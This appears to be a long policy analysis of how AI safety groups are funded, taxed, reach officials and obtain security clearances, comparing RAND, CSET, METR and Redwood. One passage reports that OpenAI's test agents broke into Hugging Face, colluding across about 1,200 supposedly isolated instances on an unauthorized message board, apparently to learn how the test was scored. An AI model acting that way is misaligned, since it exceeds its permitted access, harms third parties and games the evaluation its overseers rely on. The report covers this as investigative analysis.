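The IRS treats a new charity as publicly supported for its first five tax years if, when it applied, it could reasonably expect to attract broad support. A group that started in June 2026 and uses the calendar year for its taxes would keep that status through 2030. For 2031, it would have to pass the public support test using its figures for either 2026 to 2030 or 2027 to 2031. If it failed on both, it would have to file a foundation's return and pay a tax on its investment income for 2031, and the rest of the foundation rules would apply from 2032.

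Resolution, which works on alignment, faces a similar problem because Coefficient Giving is its only funder at first. If one private foundation paid the whole $160 million and Resolution had no other support, only 2% would count as public support, however large the grant. The group hopes to raise money from several sources later, and it has both tax and strategic reasons to do so.

The route the money takes can change the result. The 2% cap generally doesn't apply to gifts from a publicly supported charity, unless a donor earmarked the money for the recipient. Many wealthy people give through donor-advised funds, accounts at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. Tax advisers have generally counted those grants in full, though the IRS said in 2017 that it was considering a change. A charity can also ask to leave an "unusual grant" out of the calculation. That exception suits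 an unexpected gift from a stranger better than yearly funding from a donor who helped create the group. The IRS's *Audit Technique Guide For Public Charities* tells auditors to check whether a charity keeps using such grants to pay its operating costs.

A group that failed the test could continue its research as a private foundation, but it would face more paperwork, rules on how much it spends each year and strict limits on dealings with its insiders. Other foundations would have to supervise their grants to it more closely, which might discourage some from funding it.

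A group with a host avoids most of this. Schools are public charities by definition and need no particular mix of donors, so Open Philanthropy could pay nearly all of CSET's costs without affecting Georgetown's status. A fiscal sponsor must pass the test, but it counts the project's gifts with everything else it receives. If a sponsor with $20 million of public support received the $9 million grant, its public share would still be about 71%. With only $3 million of public support, its share would be 27%, and it would need the fallback test itself.

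The project also has to be part of the host. If the group is a separate charity and the host only passes a foundation's money along, the IRS treats the gift as coming from the foundation and applies the 2% cap.

### What charities may spend on lobbying

Under the same test, a public charity may lobby Congress as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its work, but it may not take part in election campaigns at all. "Substantial" is vague, so the law lets most charities choose a fixed spending limit instead. They may spend 20% of the first $500,000 of their charitable budget on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the remainder, up to a total of $1 million a year. A group that spends $10 million a year could spend up to $650,000 on lobbying, with no more than a quarter of that going to urging the public to contact legislators.

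A private foundation owes a 20% tax on whatever it spends on lobbying, so in practice foundations avoid it. They may still publish nonpartisan research, even if it reaches a view on a bill, and give technical advice when a congressional committee asks for it in writing. They may also give general support to a public charity that lobbies, provided they don't earmark the money for lobbying. A policy group that failed the public support test would therefore have to give up its lobbying budget.

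Tax law defines lobbying as an attempt to influence specific legislation, so a group can brief the Pentagon on how to protect AI models from theft, or explain AI risks to a senator's staff, without using any of its lobbying allowance. Asking that senator to vote for a particular bill does count toward the allowance. Founders who want to lobby heavily can set up a sister organization under section 501(c)(4), which has no fixed limit on lobbying, but its donors get no charitable deduction.

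RAND is also a charity, so it too must avoid substantial lobbying. A donor who mainly wants to pass a bill would therefore do better to fund an advocacy group, even if RAND were willing to help.

### Why founders want to be independent

Founders who stay outside established institutions mostly want distance from AI companies and the freedom to work at a company's pace. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives both reasons. It argues that AI developers are building a dangerous technology with more money and tighter feedback than the people studying its safety, and that academic researchers and small nonprofits do good work but more slowly. Resolution wants a large team, a lot of computing power and pay well above nonprofit levels, though it won't match the equity that AI companies offer. It plans to use the grant either to speed up progress or to find evidence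 of why alignment is hard, which an AI company might be less eager to look for.

The size of the grant shows how far Coefficient Giving accepts the argument. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant is nearly four times the total of the seven AI gifts to RAND, and it went to a group about a month old. Still, Coefficient Giving made $52 million of it conditional on Resolution's success in hiring and its need for computing power.

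In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger said that governments move slowly and have struggled to keep staff at their AI safety institutes, and that companies should not regulate themselves. He argued that donors can pay for expertise before governments are ready to use it, and that regulators can hire the experts later. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to study the attack that OpenAI's AI agents made on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. When Smith asked about Redwood, Berger said that such a group clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Open Philanthropy helped Redwood get started. The first four grants totaled $9.42 million, according to the Longterm Wiki, and Coefficient Giving added $36 million in November 2025.

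Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that much of the new money for independent groups will come from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. The budgets of groups that check these companies will therefore rise and fall with the companies' value, even if the groups take no orders from them.

CSET's leaders gave a different reason. Murdick said its funding let experts set the research agenda "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". A RAND researcher working on a sponsor's task has less of that freedom.

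Distance from AI companies favors a new group over a company's own safety team, but does little to favor it over RAND, which is also a nonprofit outside the companies. The arguments for a new group over RAND are focus and speed. Resolution's founders can devote everything to alignment, which RAND's CAST doesn't list among its subjects, and they don't have to fit their pay and hiring to an institution that mostly does other work.

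Some groups that now look independent started inside other organizations. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, and tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before it separated in December 2023. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington-focused think tank, grew out of the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that acted as its fiscal sponsor. Both could hire and publish before they had to run their own organizations. Redwood and Resolution came closer to starting from nothing, and both needed one donor willing to pay most of their costs.

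That donor is usually Coefficient Giving. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that it gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025, across 226 grants, while Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder on its list, gave $60 million. A founder whom Coefficient Giving turns down has far fewer places to seek funding. Other funding may become easier to find in 2026, when the bulletin expects Longview to give $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, to give $250 million.

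### Groups that closed

The Center for AI Policy opened in Washington in 2023, met congressional staff and published a draft bill that would have required licenses for the most powerful AI systems. It closed in 2025 after it ran out of money and no large funder stepped in. A defense research center that lost the same amount of funding could move its staff to other projects.

A university host can also shut a group down. The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, did much to establish the study of AI risk and had willing donors. By the institute's own account, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and the university closed it in April 2024. Fiscal sponsors pose a similar risk. Effective Ventures decided to release all its projects after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders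 had been among its major donors, so even healthy projects had to find new homes.

Other groups drift from their purpose. Ought, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded to study how AI could help people reason, turned its research assistant, Elicit, into a company in 2023. That may have been good for users, but it left donors with a business rather than a safety group.

Nobody keeps a full list of groups that published a few papers and found no readers. A donor who judges the odds from CSET, METR and Redwood is looking only at groups that lasted. Open Philanthropy described its approach to CSET as "hits-based", meaning that it expected many grants to fail and a few to succeed well enough to justify the rest. A donor with money for only one new group can't spread the risk that way, and should expect worse odds than these three examples suggest.

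## How quickly each reaches officials, and why they are believed

Defense research centers and independent safety groups reach officials through much the same channels, listed below with rough estimates of how quickly each one works.

| Channel | How it starts | Who can use it | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing contract | A sponsor asks its FFRDC for a study | FFRDCs only | Days to ask, months to answer |
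| Briefing | An official asks for one, or a researcher offers | Anyone officials agree to meet | Days or weeks |
| Testimony | A congressional committee invites a witness | Anyone the committee's staff know of | Weeks |
| Loaned staff | An agency and an employer sign an agreement | Universities, FFRDCs and approved nonprofits | Months |
| Informal advice | A former colleague calls or writes | Mostly former officials | Hours or days |

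A new group can't copy the standing contract. The Air Force can put a question to Project AIR FORCE without a competition, and the researchers who answer already know the people who asked. But the contract mainly gives researchers access to the agencies that pay for it, and in 2023 the main decisions about regulating AI were up to Congress and the White House, not RAND's sponsors. IDA, which runs a center for the White House science office, had a closer contractual tie to the White House than RAND did.

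The other channels depend much more on individuals. Committee staff choose witnesses they have heard of, and a White House aide who needs a paragraph by evening calls someone who has written one before.

### How an agency borrows staff

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a federal agency can borrow an employee from a university, an FFRDC, a state or local government, or certain other nonprofits. The employee works inside the agency and keeps the job at home. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* sets out the rules (OPM, the Office of Personnel Management, oversees the federal workforce). A loan works like this:

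1. Managers at the agency decide that they need the person. OPM says the employee's own wishes should not drive the loan.
2. The agency checks that the employer is eligible. A nonprofit sends its articles of incorporation, its bylaws, the IRS letter confirming its nonprofit status and an account of its work. One agency's approval is permanent, and other agencies can rely on it.
3. The agency, the employer and the employee agree in writing on duties, length and pay. OPM doesn't have to approve.
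4. The employee serves for up to two years, which the agency can extend by two more. Either side can end the loan at any time.

The agency may pay all, part or none of the employee's salary and benefits. OPM advises that whoever benefits more should pay more, but the two sides negotiate the split. Suppose a researcher costs a nonprofit $200,000 a year and the agency agrees to cover a quarter. The nonprofit keeps the researcher on its payroll, bills the agency for $50,000 and raises the other $150,000 from donors. Those donors are then paying most of the cost of someone who works full-time on government business under government supervision, and they have no right to direct that work.

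Some conflict-of-interest law covers borrowed employees. For example, they cannot take part in matters in which their home organization has a financial interest. This rule matters a good deal for a company's employee but probably much less for someone from a policy group, because a group that wants stricter AI rules rarely stands to make money from them.

Defense research centers have a small head start in lending staff to agencies. When OPM revised the rules in the 1990s, it explained that FFRDCs on the government's official list are eligible automatically, while other organizations need approval. A researcher in RAND's CAST, which is outside the FFRDCs, would presumably be covered by RAND's own approval as a nonprofit. A new charity has to wait for its IRS letter, and its staff must have been in their jobs for 90 days before an agency can borrow them, though the two waits can overlap. A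 center inside a university, such as CSET, doesn't have to wait for an IRS letter.

OES's *IPA Toolkit*, a guide from the government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, reports staff loans that took as little as 5% of a person's time, about two hours a week. But GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, found that borrowed staff made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce at each of four agencies, including parts of the Pentagon, in every fiscal year from 2016 to 2020. It also found that the Office of Personnel Management's data were too incomplete to show how often the whole government uses the program, so the number of people AI groups have lent is unknown.

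Donors and politicians have both noticed that a few well-placed people can still matter. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz complained to federal agencies that loaned AI staff might serve their funders, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Internal approvals can also slow loans. The Department of Energy's *PF 2026-13 Contractor Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) and Detail Assignments Approval* (December 2025) confirms that some loans of staff from the department's laboratories need approval from the Secretary's office.

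### What RAND staff did in 2023

RAND's AI staff had unusual access to Congress and the White House in 2023. How much of that access the gifts could have paid for depends on when they were made.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Distance from the first gift |
|---|---|---|
| March 8 | Matheny testifies to a Senate committee | One month before |
| April 19 | Jeff Alstott emails a plan for licensing AI developers | The same month |
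| September 19 | Alstott testifies to a Senate subcommittee | Five months after |
| October 30 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | Six months after |

In the March hearing, Matheny gave senators eight recommendations (*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, 2023). He wanted the government to consider a regulatory framework for AI and ways to track where high-performance computing hardware goes and how it is used. He also suggested bringing private-sector AI experts into government through short-term and part-time appointments. At the time, RAND had not yet received any of the seven AI gifts. In April he warned another group of lawmakers that AI models could help people develop cyber and biological weapons and run disinformation campaigns, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023).

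Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House. On April 19 he emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups started by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He attached a detailed proposal to require licenses for advanced AI, which he said he had already shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. Politico reported the email that October in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday confirmed the email's contents and said Alstott wanted privacy because the proposal wasn't final.

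The number 40 comes from Alstott, and sharing a document with staff doesn't mean they read it. Still, the date makes it unlikely that Open Philanthropy's money paid for the proposal. The funder has published the month of its gift but not the day. Even if the money arrived on April 1, Alstott had less than three weeks to write a detailed plan and get it to 40 people. RAND might have started the work because it expected the gift, but even then Alstott already had his contacts.

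By September the proposal had become milder, at least in public. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) made six recommendations to the Senate and did not call for licenses by name. He came closest with an independent assessment of the most powerful models, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Regulators could hold back a model that failed. He built openly on Matheny's earlier testimony. His first recommendation, that owners of large computing clusters report them to the government, developed the hardware tracking Matheny had raised in March.

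Six weeks later Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). Its rules, like the ones Alstott had asked for, measure a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| Alstott's recommendation, September 2023 | Biden's order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Owners report clusters of, for example, more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them and check who uses them | Owners report clusters above 10^20 operations per second. Commerce proposes rules that make cloud providers report foreign customers' large training runs |
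| Developers of models above, for example, 10^26 operations protect them from theft | Developers of models above 10^26 operations report how they protect them |
| Independent assessors test models during training and before release, and regulators can hold back unsafe ones | Developers report the results of safety tests |
| Companies and government get a safe harbor for sharing safety problems | Nothing comparable in the reporting rules |
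| Gene-synthesis companies check their customers | The White House science office sets up a screening framework that covers customers |
| Companies screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework covers dangerous sequences |

How much of this RAND wrote is in dispute. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter in which Cruz, then its senior Republican, asked Matheny to explain RAND's role. Cruz wrote that Matheny had admitted RAND helped draft the order, while a RAND spokesperson had mentioned only initial recommendations for some provisions. He also cited Politico reporting that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which contains the rules in the table. Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, interviewed Brendan Bordelon, the Politico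 reporter who broke the story, and wrote that RAND staff had shaped parts of the order.

Cruz claimed that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations, but only five have a counterpart in its reporting and biosecurity rules, and the most demanding one became only a duty to report. The order gave nobody the power to hold back a model, and it required developers to describe their security but not to improve it.

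The matching figure of 10^26 suggests copying but doesn't prove it. Alstott described it as several times larger than any model so far, so anyone who wanted a rule covering only future models might have chosen the same round number. The thresholds for clusters don't match. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, could do roughly 1 to 2 × 10^15 operations per second, depending on the precision of the numbers. The order's 10^20 therefore meant about 50,000 to 100,000 chips, or five to ten times Alstott's example, so if RAND did supply the first draft, someone in government changed it.

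An executive order was also the quickest way to turn advice into rules, and the easiest to undo. Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In an order of January 23, reproduced by CustomsMobile, Trump told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's. A licensing law like the one Alstott outlined in April 2023 would have been harder to repeal, but Congress never passed one.

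### What RAND's name added

Matheny and Alstott had most of the relevant contacts before they worked for RAND. Matheny had worked in the White House on the National Security Council staff and in the science office, and had sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Alstott had managed IARPA programs on AI and biosecurity, then worked in the same two White House offices. Schreckinger reports that some RAND staff came from the Biden administration in 2022, so many of their old colleagues were probably still in their jobs in the spring of 2023. The biosecurity part of the order gave the lead to the science office, where Alstott had been an assistant director.

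The September 19 hearing allows a rough comparison because witnesses from three institutions sat on one panel. Alstott appeared beside Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Dewey Murdick, the director of CSET. The chair, Maggie Hassan, introduced all three as experts "who have previously served as government officials" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). In his written statement, Murdick (2023) drew on CSET's analysis as well as his own experience. At this hearing, the witness from a long-established defense research center had no more access than the witness from a young, donor-funded one.

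One panel is not enough to settle the matter, and the committee had chosen a different mix of witnesses in March. Matheny testified then beside Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (U.S. Senate, 2023). Two of the six witnesses at the two hearings were from RAND.

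RAND did pay the two men for the work and give them colleagues, some of whom reportedly helped with the drafts. Its name probably made it easier for White House staff to accept outside text, since the government has taken advice from RAND for 75 years and would have found an advocacy group's draft more awkward to defend. RAND also often hires former officials. Jim Mitre, the first head of the RAND division that took in the AI work, had spent over a decade in the Pentagon, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Continuing to hire such people would let RAND keep its contacts after any one of them left.

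But RAND's best-known advantage, its review process, played no formal part. Alstott kept the licensing proposal separate from RAND's reports, and the testimony carried a note that it was not a research publication and gave only his own views. Most likely, RAND gained access quickly in 2023 mainly because of two people's careers, and its name made the result more acceptable. The gifts enlarged the team that could use the access. If the two had gone to CSET in 2022, they might well have reached the same offices, since Matheny had moved from CSET to the White House only a year earlier.

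### Access that independent groups won

Public statements are the cheapest way to reach officials. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that placed the "risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement. It had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022, almost the same amount that RAND got the following April.

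The one-sentence statement was newsworthy because its signatories included people who were building the technology. Hardly any officials had reason to know the name of the Center for AI Safety. The statement helped put extinction on the agenda within weeks, but it proposed no rules. RAND staff were offering definitions and thresholds that summer. The two kinds of work probably helped each other, because Alstott's numbers were more useful to a senator who had already started to worry.

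Independent groups can also form formal ties with government. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, adopted METR's software. The U.S. Commerce Department set up a consortium of about 200 organizations to advise its own AI Safety Institute, according to Nover's *Biden preaches AI safety*. The consortium's subjects included testing models for dangerous capabilities, which is METR's specialty. But Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were also members, and a donor can learn little from membership in a group that large about whose advice officials took.

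The investigations of the Hugging Face attack are stronger evidence. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into the platform the week before, during a test of their hacking skills. METR and Redwood published their findings alongside OpenAI's on August 26, so their work took at most 37 days. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

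Writing that account required access inside the company. The investigators had to read the agents' messages and reasoning and judge whether 700 agents had acted with a common purpose, which takes people who work with such systems every day. Redwood's years of research on AI control, which looked speculative at first, were good preparation. RAND had studied the theft of AI models and partnered with METR on Canary, but OpenAI did not choose it for the investigation.

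Companies control this kind of access, and officials benefit from it second-hand. OpenAI decided whom to let in and, presumably, what they could see. An official who wants to know what happened will still turn to METR and Redwood, because they know more about it than anyone else outside OpenAI. That gives a small technical group standing with officials that it could not have gained by asking for meetings.

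Demand for such groups is growing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The pledges are voluntary, and they don't specify who the evaluators will be or whether they can speak freely to government. Few organizations can do this work, so a donor who wants to meet the demand would probably do better to expand METR or Redwood, or RAND's side of Canary, than to found a group that would need two years to build a reputation.

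### Why officials believe an adviser

Officials rarely have time to check an adviser's evidence, so they rely on signs that someone else has checked it or that the adviser has no reason to mislead them.

Peer review is a sign of reliability because outsiders have had a chance to find mistakes. It helps RAND most with finished studies and much less with fast work. Phone calls, draft clauses and hearing statements reach officials before any reviewer could have read them, as Alstott's proposals did.

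**Track record** favors RAND on defense questions, where an official may have used its studies for twenty years. That record counts for less on advanced AI because the subject is so new, and METR can point to results there that AI companies take seriously. A group founded this year has only its founders' records.

**Perceived neutrality** is the most contested sign. RAND would still have work if AI turned out to be harmless, so an official can learn something from its researchers' warnings. With a group devoted to AI risk, an official can guess the conclusion before reading the report. RAND loses some of this advantage when officials learn about its donor money, as Cruz's letter shows. Hiday told Politico that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, but a skeptical official has to take that on trust.

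**Technical skill** can make up for a lack of the other signs of credibility. Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican in September 2023, said he had heard from many "luminaries" but expected more from the three witnesses because they were closer to the "nitty gritty". He added that most 76-year-olds, himself included, could barely use a smartphone. A senator in that position needs someone who can explain how a chip threshold would work, regardless of where that person is employed.

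Romney's reaction also shows how easily observers can overrate the effect of testimony. In his opening remarks, before any witness spoke, he said he was more terrified of AI than hopeful. He also listed testing before release and tracking powerful chips among the ideas he had heard. Politico later quoted him as saying that Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", and took this as a sign that their testimony had influenced him. The witnesses did not cause his fear, though they may have strengthened his views or given him useful detail.

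Nobody seems to have published a survey asking congressional staff or agency officials whether they trust RAND more than CSET or METR. The nearest experiment, reported in 2016 by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, tested whether campaign donors get more access to Congress. A political organization sought meetings between 191 congressional offices and its members, all of whom had given to campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and senior policymakers in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often. The experiment shows how much the description of otherwise similar visitors can affect their access, but it didn't test whose analysis the offices would believe.

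A donor could pay for a similar test. The same researcher would offer the same AI briefing to the offices of all 535 voting members of Congress, with each office randomly assigned an invitation from either RAND or an independent safety group. The researcher would need a real post at both so that both invitations were honest. If 10% of offices accepted the safety group's invitation and 20% accepted RAND's, a single round would very probably detect the difference. If RAND's name raised acceptance only from 10% to 15%, the test would need about 1,360 offices to detect it reliably, more than twice as many as exist.

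Records and staff changes would be easier sources of evidence. RAND could publish the dates on which officials asked for AI briefings, who asked, and whether they asked for a person or for the institution. Requests that went to RAND researchers with no government background would suggest that officials trust the institution, especially if the officials had never met those researchers. So would requests that continued after Matheny and Alstott left.

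The change of president in January 2025 offers another test, because it removed many of their former colleagues from the White House. If Trump's White House asked RAND for text on AI, as Biden's reportedly did, that would be better evidence than RAND's work for the Pentagon's AI office in fiscal 2025. That work doesn't settle the question, because the fiscal year began under Biden and RAND could have reached a defense office through its older contracts.

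## Security clearances and the supply of cleared staff

An official who trusts an outside adviser may still be unable to show her the evidence, because some of it is classified. Before she can see it, the government has to grant her a personnel clearance and her employer a facility clearance. RAND has had a facility clearance for decades. A new group starts without one and isn't allowed to apply.

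### How a researcher gets a clearance

A researcher can't apply for herself either. For someone who works at a contractor such as RAND, the process is:

1. Her employer requests the clearance. It may do so only if she needs classified information for government work that the employer has won or is competing for. A business cannot get a clearance for someone "on speculation", as *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?*, an article on a job board for cleared workers, explains.
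2. She fills in a questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record.
3. Investigators check her answers. Most of them work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon.
4. Adjudicators decide whether to trust her with information up to a given level, usually Secret or Top Secret.
5. She signs a nondisclosure agreement. After that she may see only what her task requires.

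Reports that could expose intelligence sources need a further approval. The government calls them sensitive compartmented information, or SCI.

In 2026 DCSA gave an industry advisory committee its latest average times for contractors' staff, which ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
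| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

These averages cover every case, whereas the government used to report only the fastest 90%. On the older basis, ClearanceJobs (2026) gave 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret in the last three months of 2025. Comparing the two sets of figures therefore can't show whether the process has slowed down.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives shorter times for the whole government, including civil servants, again for the fastest 90%. From January to March 2026, the category that includes Secret took 85 days against a target of 40, and the one that includes Top Secret took 148 days against a target of 75.

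All these numbers may be somewhat wrong. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, Congress's audit office, GAO, found that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, about a third of it by more than 20%. GAO linked some of the errors to a calculation mistake at DCSA.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of the people the government vets start work after a preliminary decision, before their vetting is finished, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Preliminary decisions for the highest-risk positions took 24 days on average in the spring of 2026. But being allowed to start work doesn't give a contractor's researcher access to classified information, which requires at least an interim clearance.

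### How an organization gets one

The rules for contractors are in Part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the current text, eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, only an agency with classified work to award or a contractor that already has a clearance can request a facility clearance for an organization. (The rule calls this "sponsoring" the organization, which is unrelated to sponsoring an FFRDC.) The request can come while organizations are still competing for a contract, if they need classified information to compete.

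An organization can't apply for its own facility clearance because the government grants clearances to get its own work done. Each cleared organization is another place where secrets could leak, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) has to inspect it. A contractor may not advertise its facility clearance, and DCSA can end the clearance when the need for access ends. So a safety group can't get cleared first and then look for classified work, and it could lose its clearance when its only classified contract finishes.

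Once someone has made the request, the organization has to meet several conditions:

- **Legal standing.** It must exist under US law, have its offices in the United States or its territories, and have a record of honest dealing.
- **Cleared officers.** The senior manager, a facility security officer and an official in charge of detecting insider threats must all hold personnel clearances. The last two must be employees and US citizens. One person can usually do both security jobs.
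- **Limited foreign influence.** DCSA reviews foreign ownership, control or influence, including foreign income and board members who aren't US citizens.
- **Secure storage, if it will keep classified material.** This needs separate approval. Without it, staff have to read documents at an agency's or a partner's offices.

The foreign influence review could matter to AI safety groups, which often draw money and staff from other countries. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, distributes money that comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer. A foreign donor or director does not disqualify a group, but DCSA may require it to limit that person's power. Under some of these arrangements, access to the most sensitive material (SCI, codes and nuclear weapons data) also requires approval from the agency that controls it, according to the Information Security Oversight Office,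 which oversees the government's classification rules.

Incomplete paperwork slows many groups down. According to Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, DCSA handles about 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67% as incomplete. It publishes no processing time, and an organization has 20 days to submit its forms. In its June plan, DCSA (2026) promised to complete 90% of facility and foreign-influence reviews within 14 days of receiving the paperwork. The goal is for a system it expects to finish by the end of fiscal 2027, so a new group can't count on it yet.

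A new group has two possible shortcuts. An agency can request a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract, but it must show a compelling need and formally accept the risk. An established contractor can also bring in the group as a subcontractor. If RAND won a classified contract to test AI models and needed METR's help, it could request a facility clearance for METR.

### Three researchers who start on the same day

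Suppose three American AI researchers change jobs on November 2, 2026, and all need access to Top Secret information. The first joins RAND, which has work for her on a government sponsor's project. The second joins a new safety group with no classified contract. The third, who has a Top Secret clearance from an earlier job, joins the same group. On May 3, 2027, an agency asks DCSA to clear the group for a classified project.

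| Date | Joins RAND | Joins the new group | Joins the new group, already cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2, 2026 | RAND requests her clearance | Nobody can request one | Her access ends with her old job |
| February 27, 2027 | Investigation ends | Still waiting | Still waiting |
| May 3, 2027 | Adjudicators are considering her case | Agency requests the group's clearance | Agency requests the group's clearance |
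| July 3, 2027 | She is cleared | The group's officers are under investigation | She may have access, if the group's officers were cleared before they joined |
| January 21, 2028 | | She and the officers are cleared | She has access, if the group had to wait for its officers |

These dates use the 243-day average and assume the group files everything on its 20th day. An interim clearance could make any of them earlier, while a foreign relative or a missing form could make them later. At Secret level, the RAND researcher would finish on May 18, 2027.

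The second researcher waits almost 15 months for a clearance, including six months before an agency takes an interest. Without that interest, she would never get a clearance through the group. Her chief executive can't shorten the wait by spending more money.

The third researcher's clearance is more useful to RAND than to the group. A November 2018 directive generally requires agencies to accept each other's clearance decisions (Federation of American Scientists, 2018), and DCSA takes up to two days to approve a move within the Department of War. If she had joined RAND, she could have been reading classified reports that week. The new group has no classified reports for her to read, though she could be useful later as its security officer. A group that expects classified work should look for a chief executive and a security officer who already have clearances, because waiting for the officers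 to be cleared is the longest stage whose length can be predicted.

RAND's advantage also depends on what the researcher does there. Donor-funded work at CAST, RAND's AI center, doesn't by itself give her a reason to see classified information. RAND needs a government task to justify a clearance request, so a donor who wants cleared staff is relying on the rest of RAND to provide that task.

### Where foreign citizens drop out

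All three researchers were American because foreign citizens, including permanent residents, normally can't get a US clearance. Agencies can request a limited authorization for a person with rare skills, but they seldom do, and it goes no higher than Secret. Naturalization usually takes five years from permanent residence, so someone who got a green card this autumn could apply for a clearance in about 2031.

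The citizenship requirement excludes a large part of the field. More than half of computer science doctorates from American universities go to students on temporary visas. Many of the best-known people in AI safety are British, Canadian or continental European, and a group run by one of them would have to put an American in charge to get a facility clearance.

The rule affects some jobs that involve no secrets. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Fellowship, which donors helped start, required applicants to be able to get a US or UK clearance. That ruled out most foreign citizens in the United States, even though fellows spent most of their time on research that RAND could publish. The British posts were open to foreigners who had lived in the UK for at least a year.

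Fellowships outside RAND can be more flexible about citizenship. Open Philanthropy's policy fellowship took foreign citizens who didn't need a visa, and a green card was enough to work at a think tank. Congressional offices may legally hire permanent residents, though some prefer citizens. Executive agencies are the hardest for noncitizens to enter. An independent technical group can hire anyone who can get a work visa, an advantage if it needs machine-learning talent more than access to classified information.

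### What classified access is worth

Classified information could improve work on AI risk. A researcher who knows which foreign agencies are trying to steal model weights, and how, can judge whether a company's defenses would hold. Classified information could also improve testing. If a model describes how to build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator without access to weapons data can't tell whether the answer is correct. For this reason, in 2024 Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains U.S. warheads, test its Claude models.

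Access to classified information also lets advisers take part in debates within the government. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security had a classified annex, so people who couldn't read it could comment on only part of the policy. A cleared adviser can learn why officials rejected an idea and offer a better one. But she sees only what her task requires, so if she is cleared for one Air Force project, she won't learn what the CIA knows about Chinese AI companies.

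People who receive access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) agree to let the government review related writing before publication for the rest of their lives, even after they leave the job. Most AI company engineers can't read a classified report, and neither can journalists, many congressional staff, or foreign officials whose cooperation any international limit on AI would require. Other researchers can't check it or build on it. In a small group, clearances also keep some staff from knowing why a project changed direction.

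Donors should therefore ask whether the question they care about needs secrets. Roughly:

| Question | Need for classified information |
|---|---|
| Do models deceive their developers, and can developers control models that do? | None. Researchers need models and computing power |
| Can a model carry out long tasks or cyberattacks on its own? | Little, though intelligence agencies know more about real attackers |
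| Could a model help someone make a biological weapon? | Some. Much of the underlying science is public |
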